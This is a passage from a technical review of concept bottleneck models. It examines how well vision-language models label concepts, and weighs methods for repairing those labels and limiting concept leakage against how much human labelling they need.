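The last row is the test described in the previous section, where near-perfect accuracy on the abstract patterns did not predict the result on the objects. In the second row, concept accuracy fell to 70%, yet the correct rule still identified 99% of the objects and the learned directions were almost ideal. The predictor had probably learned the right concepts but set the wrong cut-off between "present" and "absent", perhaps because a group of striped objects gives a stronger signal than a single one. The same problem may explain some of the low concept accuracy with CLIP's and DINOv3's labels.

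To predict the damage without labelling any of the task's images, the team uses an existing result from learning theory:

error on the task ≤ error on the source + ½ d + Ω + λ

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω allows for limited data, and λ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both sets. If the concept means the same thing in both, λ should be small. To estimate d, the team trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and records its error rate ε:

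d ≈ 2 (1 − 2ε)

The distance d is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). Across pairs of the four Elements sources, the correlation between d and the concept predictor's drop in accuracy was above 0.9.

The team repeated the test with CUB and Broden and found a correlation above 0.85, but this is weaker support. Two datasets give only four pairings, two of which match a dataset with itself. For each concept, the positive examples came from the source dataset and the negative ones from the target. When the source and target were different datasets, a predictor could succeed in training by recognising which dataset an image came from, without learning the concept. The team chose this design because developers often have unlabelled target images to use as negatives. The failure is therefore realistic, but it isn't caused only by a change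 in how the concept looks. The team also matched concepts loosely, pairing CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body", which breaks the assumption that the concept keeps its meaning.

### Newer labellers

Most of the labellers in these experiments are small or old by 2026 standards. CLIP dates from 2021, and the Trento team chose LLaVA-Phi3 as a compromise between quality and speed. The team expected larger models such as Llama 3.2 Vision to label more accurately but left them out, noting that developers rarely use them for labelling because they need so much computing power. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best multimodal models of 2026 would do. Newer models aren't necessarily more accurate, though, as DINOv3's labels gave nearly the same concept accuracy on Elements as CLIP's.

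*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more encouraging results. In its system, LangCBM, a VLM describes an image's visual concepts in words, and a smaller program then extracts the concepts and predicts the answer. The paper reports accurate concept predictions after the VLM was fine-tuned, or trained further for this task. This doesn't show that a VLM can label concepts well without that training. Several of the Trento researchers also worked on *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), which still treats VLM labels as likely to produce lower-quality concepts and adds a small number of human labels.

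All of these tests use images, but the derivation about cancelling errors doesn't depend on that. If a language model marks "friendly staff" as present in every enthusiastic restaurant review, its mistakes will correlate with the tone of the text, and a concept predictor trained on those labels will measure enthusiasm.

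## Can machine-made concepts be repaired, and how much human labelling does it take?

A developer with 100 concepts and 10,000 images would need to make a million yes-or-no judgements to label everything by hand. At five seconds each, that is about 1,400 hours. Judging 20 examples of each concept takes 2,000 judgements, or less than three hours. Most of the repairs researchers have tried need an amount of labelling between these two, though a few need almost no human labels.

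### Labelling a few images per class

Sharpness-aware training and preference optimisation limit the harm from wrong labels, and VLG-CBM uses a different machine labeller, but none of them adds correct labels from people. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a small number of such labels. It takes existing human-written concepts, including CUB's full list of 312, and scores them with CLIP.

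CLIP tends to spread a bird's main colour over its whole body. For one orange and black bird, its highest scores included an orange throat, forehead, upper tail and wing. The team therefore adds a learned correction to each of CLIP's scores:

ĉⱼ(x) = e_V(x) · e_T(phrase j) + wⱼ · z(x)

The first term is CLIP's usual comparison of image and phrase. In the second, z(x) is an average of CLIP's features for the patches of the image, and wⱼ holds the new weights for concept j. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

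- A concept loss compares the scores with human labels, and is zero for images that have none.
- A contrastive loss pulls together the concept scores of two images from the same class and pushes them away from those of other classes.
- A classification loss penalises wrong final answers.

The contrastive loss spreads the effect of a few human labels to unlabelled images of the same class. After training, "a black coloured wing" replaced the orange wing among the top-scoring concepts for the bird above.

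| Dataset | Concepts | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, before and after | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 9 | 24.4% → 63.5% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 8 | 58.9% → 77.5% | 95.6% → 98.5% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 10 | 49.0% → 81.1% | 90.1% → 93.2% |

In the third column, which Selvaraj and colleagues call "concept labels per class", each label seems to be the full list of concept values for one image, because they equate nine labels per class on CUB with 30% of the total, and CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. Nine photographs of each of 200 species, with 312 concepts per photograph, require more than half a million judgements. The reduction in labelling is much larger on AwA2, where ten images per class require 42,500 judgements.

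The concept accuracies can't be ordinary accuracy scores, because always answering "absent" would score far above 63.5% on CUB. The measure may count only the concepts that are present. The scores improve greatly on all three datasets, but a reader can't tell from them how many of the concepts displayed for a bird to trust.

The contrastive loss also has a drawback that Selvaraj and colleagues do not test. It pulls a white-bellied black tern's scores towards those of its black-bellied relatives, much as majority voting does. It also pushes two species' scores apart even when the species share nearly all their concepts, which rewards the model for encoding species information beyond the concepts themselves. On CUB, the repaired model beat a classifier that used the same CLIP features without a bottleneck (81.5% against 79.2%), but some of that gain could come from this leakage.

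Better scores also don't have to come from visible evidence. The AwA2 concept "smelly" is among the repaired model's eight highest-scoring concepts for a chimpanzee.

In a medical test, the team used half the available labels for 31 features of white blood cells, with a version of CLIP trained on pathology images. Accuracy on those features rose from 42.6% to 64.2%, close to the 66.1% of a predictor without a bottleneck. This result is a better guide to specialist work than the bird result, because pathologists want to know the features themselves.

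### Copying labels from similar images

A second approach copies human concept labels from some images to others. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bae, Shin and Lee developed an early version that limits the effect of wrongly copied labels. A later paper with the same title, by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), builds on concept embedding models. In it, people label the concepts in a small share of the images, and the rest have only class labels.

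For each unlabelled image, the program finds the labelled images with the most similar features and averages their concept labels, giving closer images more weight. Suppose the three nearest photographs are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first two are labelled as showing a striped chest. The weights are the reciprocals of the distances, 10, 5 and 2.5, so the new image's label for "striped chest" is 15/17.5, or about 0.86.

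A "striped chest" label copied from a similar photograph may have little to do with the chest, since the two photographs can be similar for other reasons. Hu and colleagues therefore compute a second label from a heat map of how closely each region of the image matches the concept's embedding. They average the map, apply a threshold, and penalise disagreement between the two labels. This ties the label to the image's content, but averaging discards the positions, so a heat map centred on the head could yield the same label as one centred on the chest.

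Averaged over four datasets, a model trained with human concept labels for 10% of the data had 2.44% lower concept accuracy and 3.93% lower task accuracy than the best fully supervised model. For CUB, 10% would mean labelling about three photographs per species, which would take about 67,000 judgements in total with the usual 112 concepts.

The small loss of concept accuracy may still matter, since Park and colleagues found that a drop of that size can come with a much larger drop in species accuracy. Task accuracy held up much better here, but that could be partly due to leakage through the concept embeddings.

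### Correcting a mistake the labeller keeps making

Systematic errors do lasting damage, but someone who spots the pattern can sometimes fix many labels at once. Kim and colleagues used LLaVA, a multimodal model, to label images of can openers and letter openers. They read a random sample of its answers and noticed that it often called openers wooden when they were lying on a wooden table.

The fix removes the table from the image. One model identifies the main object, Grounding DINO draws a box around it, a third model cuts it out, and LLaVA labels the cut-out object again. The share of can openers that LLaVA labelled wooden fell from 21% to 3%, and the share of letter openers fell from 41% to 11%. The share of can openers labelled as having a "knife-like shape" fell only from 90% to 86%, so that concept remained nearly useless for telling the two tools apart.

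Correcting these two concepts raised average task accuracy from 82.4% to 86.1%. Accuracy on the hardest group, can openers without a can in the picture, rose from 80% to 90%. The fix needed no human concept labels for training, but without them Kim and colleagues could judge the new answers only by common sense.

The bird photographs did have human labels to compare with. LLaVA found 92% of the concepts marked "present" in the class-level lists, but only 21% of its own "present" labels were correct. About a fifth of the lists' entries are "present", so answering "present" every time would give a precision of about 20%. The smaller LLaVA model in the previous section reached 92% precision on CUB, but its prompts named the species, while the prompts here did not. The comparison isn't controlled, but it strengthens the suspicion that the smaller model was recalling facts about species.

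Kim and colleagues then trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds using either set of labels. Average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 83.8% with LLaVA's labels. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird type and background fell only from 85.0% to 80.8%. LLaVA's labels were barely better than answering "yes" every time, but models trained on them still got a respectable score on this two-way choice.

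Another option is to discard doubtful labels, as *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does with labels from a language model. It reports that strict filtering leaves some concepts with too few training examples, so it augments the training data. Those concepts are also obvious candidates for human labelling.

### Deleting and adding concepts

A person can spot some faults in seconds. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and several descriptions of birdsong among the CUB concepts that passed automatic filtering. Checking a vocabulary takes one judgement per concept, however many images there are. The automatic filters in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* cut the CIFAR-100 list from an average of 26.4 concepts per class to 17.5, which leaves at most about 1,750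 phrases for a person to read across the 100 classes.

Kim and colleagues also automated this step, which seems to need judgement. LLaVA describes each training image in a sentence, and GPT-3 extracts keywords from the descriptions. The program then finds keywords that correlate with a class and deletes any concept too similar to one of them. This is meant to remove concepts for things that merely accompany the object, such as the can beside a can opener.

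The filter removed "a can" and "a person" from the openers' vocabulary but kept "a fridge", "a printer" and "a mailbox". It sensibly removed "a palm tree" and "a beach or ocean scene" from the bird vocabulary, but it also removed "a green body color" and "a perching posture", because "green" and "perched" were more common in descriptions of landbirds. Correlation can't distinguish a useful feature from a misleading background, since both predict the class.

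In a test on cats and dogs, the filter removed "leash", "a cat bed" and "a cat toy". With the filter, accuracy on dogs, the worse group, rose from 75.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 80.6% to 80.0%.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) have a person look at each concept's explanation and mark the concept "keep" or "remove". They point out that deletion alone can fail because the remaining concepts may still carry information from the deleted ones, or because a model that relied heavily on the deleted concepts may have learned little else.

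They therefore retrain the model on reweighted images. A classifier learns to tell the real pairings of unwanted concept scores and class labels from pairings in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the probability it gives to "shuffled", the image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose 100 photographs contain 45 waterbirds over water, 5 waterbirds over land, 5 landbirds over water and 45 landbirds over land, and the person has removed "water". Shuffling the labels would give about 25 of each combination. Each photograph of a waterbird over water therefore gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and each photograph of a waterbird over land gets 25/5, or 5. Each combination then has a total weight of 25, so the background no longer predicts the bird. The method also alters some of the typical images, for instance by adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird over water.

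Enouen and Galhotra report that accuracy in the worst group improved by up to 26% over the original model. Results were also strong when a language model chose the concepts to remove. The method needs very little human effort, but the weights come from the model's own scores for the unwanted concept. If the model wrongly gives half the lakes a low "water" score, retraining will only partly break the link.

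Deleting concepts can't help when the vocabulary lacks one the model needs. Selvaraj and colleagues' repaired model still misclassified 27 of 30 test photographs of California gulls, often as western gulls. Even the averaged human labels for the two species were very similar. Adding 32 of LaBo's phrases for each of four easily confused species cut the California gull errors to 14 and raised overall accuracy from 81.5% to 82.6%. But the new concepts had no human labels, so the model used CLIP's raw scores for them, which are the kind of score the method was meant to repair.

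### Reducing leakage during training

Even with better labels and vocabularies, a model's concept scores can carry extra information, a problem called leakage. Rounding the scores limits leakage but usually lowers accuracy. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores soft and adds a penalty for leakage. Its model, f-CBM, takes images and text together, so it can classify a news article from its picture and abstract.

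The penalty adapts Parisini and colleagues' measure of concept-task leakage, CTL:

L_leak = [ ( Î(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ) / H(y) ]²

To train on this, the team needs an estimate that changes smoothly with the scores. They draw a smooth curve of how common each score value is, once for all examples and once within each class, and average the logarithm of the ratio:

Î(ĉ; y) = (1/N) Σₙ log[ p̂(ĉₙ | yₙ) / p̂(ĉₙ) ]

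If a concept scores about the same in every class, the ratio is near 1 and the estimate is near zero. Because the difference is squared, training also penalises a score that reveals less than its label does.

The second change replaces the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer. In a linear layer, a concept's contribution to a class can only change in a straight line with its score. f-CBM's layer learns a curve for each concept and class, then adds the results. In the news model, the contribution of "athletic performance" to the Sports class rises with the score and then levels off. A reader can still plot each curve, and the concept scores don't have to be distorted as much to fit a straight line.

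The reference labels come from machines. For the news articles, Claude wrote the 195 concepts, CLIP scored them against the pictures, and a text model scored them against the abstracts. Each label is the sum of the two scores. For CUB, the team trained CLIP on the 112 human attributes to produce graded labels, and used only 15 of the 200 species.

The table compares f-CBM with independently trained and label-free models, all built on the smaller of two CLIP models. AG News and DBpedia contain only text.

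| Dataset | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, label-free | Task accuracy, f-CBM | CTL, independent | CTL, label-free | CTL, f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.6% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 0.028 | 0.212 | 0.005 |
| DBpedia | 97.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.027 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| N24News | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 0.027 | 0.388 | 0.005 |
| CUB, 15 species | 66.2% | 69.8% | 79.3% | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.026 |

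f-CBM leaks far less than the label-free model for about the same accuracy on text and news, and it is clearly more accurate on birds. With the larger CLIP model, however, its CTL on CUB was 0.045, while the independent model's was 0.025. The independent model's figures for DBpedia and N24News are identical on every measure, which may be a copying error.

The improvement in concept detection is less clear. f-CBM's errors were 0.06 to 0.20, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 for the label-free model. But the label-free method's training ignores the scale of the reference scores, so much of its error could be a difference in units. The independent model is a fairer comparison, and it detected concepts more accurately than f-CBM on all four datasets.

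Moreau and colleagues also added the penalty and the new layer to the independent model. Leakage fell by 74% on N24News and 46% on DBpedia, while task accuracy fell by 2.0% and 2.7%. Reported concept error rose by 15.7% on N24News and fell by 10.5% on DBpedia. This suggests that concept detection became worse on N24News, although they write that it became slightly worse on DBpedia.

Machine-made reference labels also limit what the leakage penalty can remove. Suppose the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and correct values of "athletic performance" would reveal 0.05 bits of it. If CLIP's biased labels reveal 0.2 bits, a model whose score also reveals 0.2 bits has learned the labeller's bias exactly, but CTL measures no leakage and the penalty is zero.

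The same caution applies to interventions. On N24News, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as the team replaced predicted scores with reference values. This is good evidence that its label predictor uses the scores as the labeller defined them, but a journalist correcting the score for "athletic performance" might mean something different by the term.

### What 2,000 judgements can check

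The table applies these methods to the developer's 100 concepts and 10,000 images, assuming 50 classes.

| What people do | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Label every concept in every image | 1,000,000 |
| Label 10% of images fully, as Hu and colleagues did | 100,000 |
| Label ten images per class fully, as Selvaraj and colleagues did on AwA2 | 50,000 |
| Judge 20 examples of each concept | 2,000 |
| Mark each concept "keep" or "remove", as Enouen and Galhotra propose | 100 |

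Two thousand judgements would label every concept in only 20 images, fewer than one image per class. The semi-supervised results therefore don't show that this budget is enough to retrain a model, and it is better suited to checking one.

Twenty examples can expose a very bad concept. One that is right only half the time has about a 2% chance of being right on 15 or more of them. Smaller faults are harder to detect. A concept that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of being right on 18 or more, so the developer could easily mistake it for one that is right 90% of the time. The average over all 100 concepts is much more precise, with a margin of error of about 2 points. That is enough to choose between two labellers, provided people judge the same randomly chosen examples for both.

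Rare concepts need a different sample. If only 5% of images show a striped chest, there is a 36% chance that 20 random images include none. The developer could instead check ten images that the model marked "present" and ten that it marked "absent". The first ten can reveal false alarms, but the second ten are too few to show how often the model misses the concept. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images show a striped chest and the model misses half of them. Only 250 of the roughly 9,750 images it marks "absent" are then wrong, and a sample of ten will usually include none of them. Choosing images just below the cut-off would find more errors but would not show how common they are.

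A small sample can also miss a fault confined to one kind of image, such as photos of terns with white bellies. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which part of the picture produced the score. A blurring test like the one in the October audit could show this, but people would first have to mark the chest in some photographs.

To check for leakage, the developer could spend the budget on complete lists for 20 images, enter the corrected values and see whether the answers get worse. A drop as large as the 67 points that Parisini and colleagues found on computer-drawn shapes would be obvious. A 15-point drop would mean three more wrong answers out of 20, which could easily be chance.
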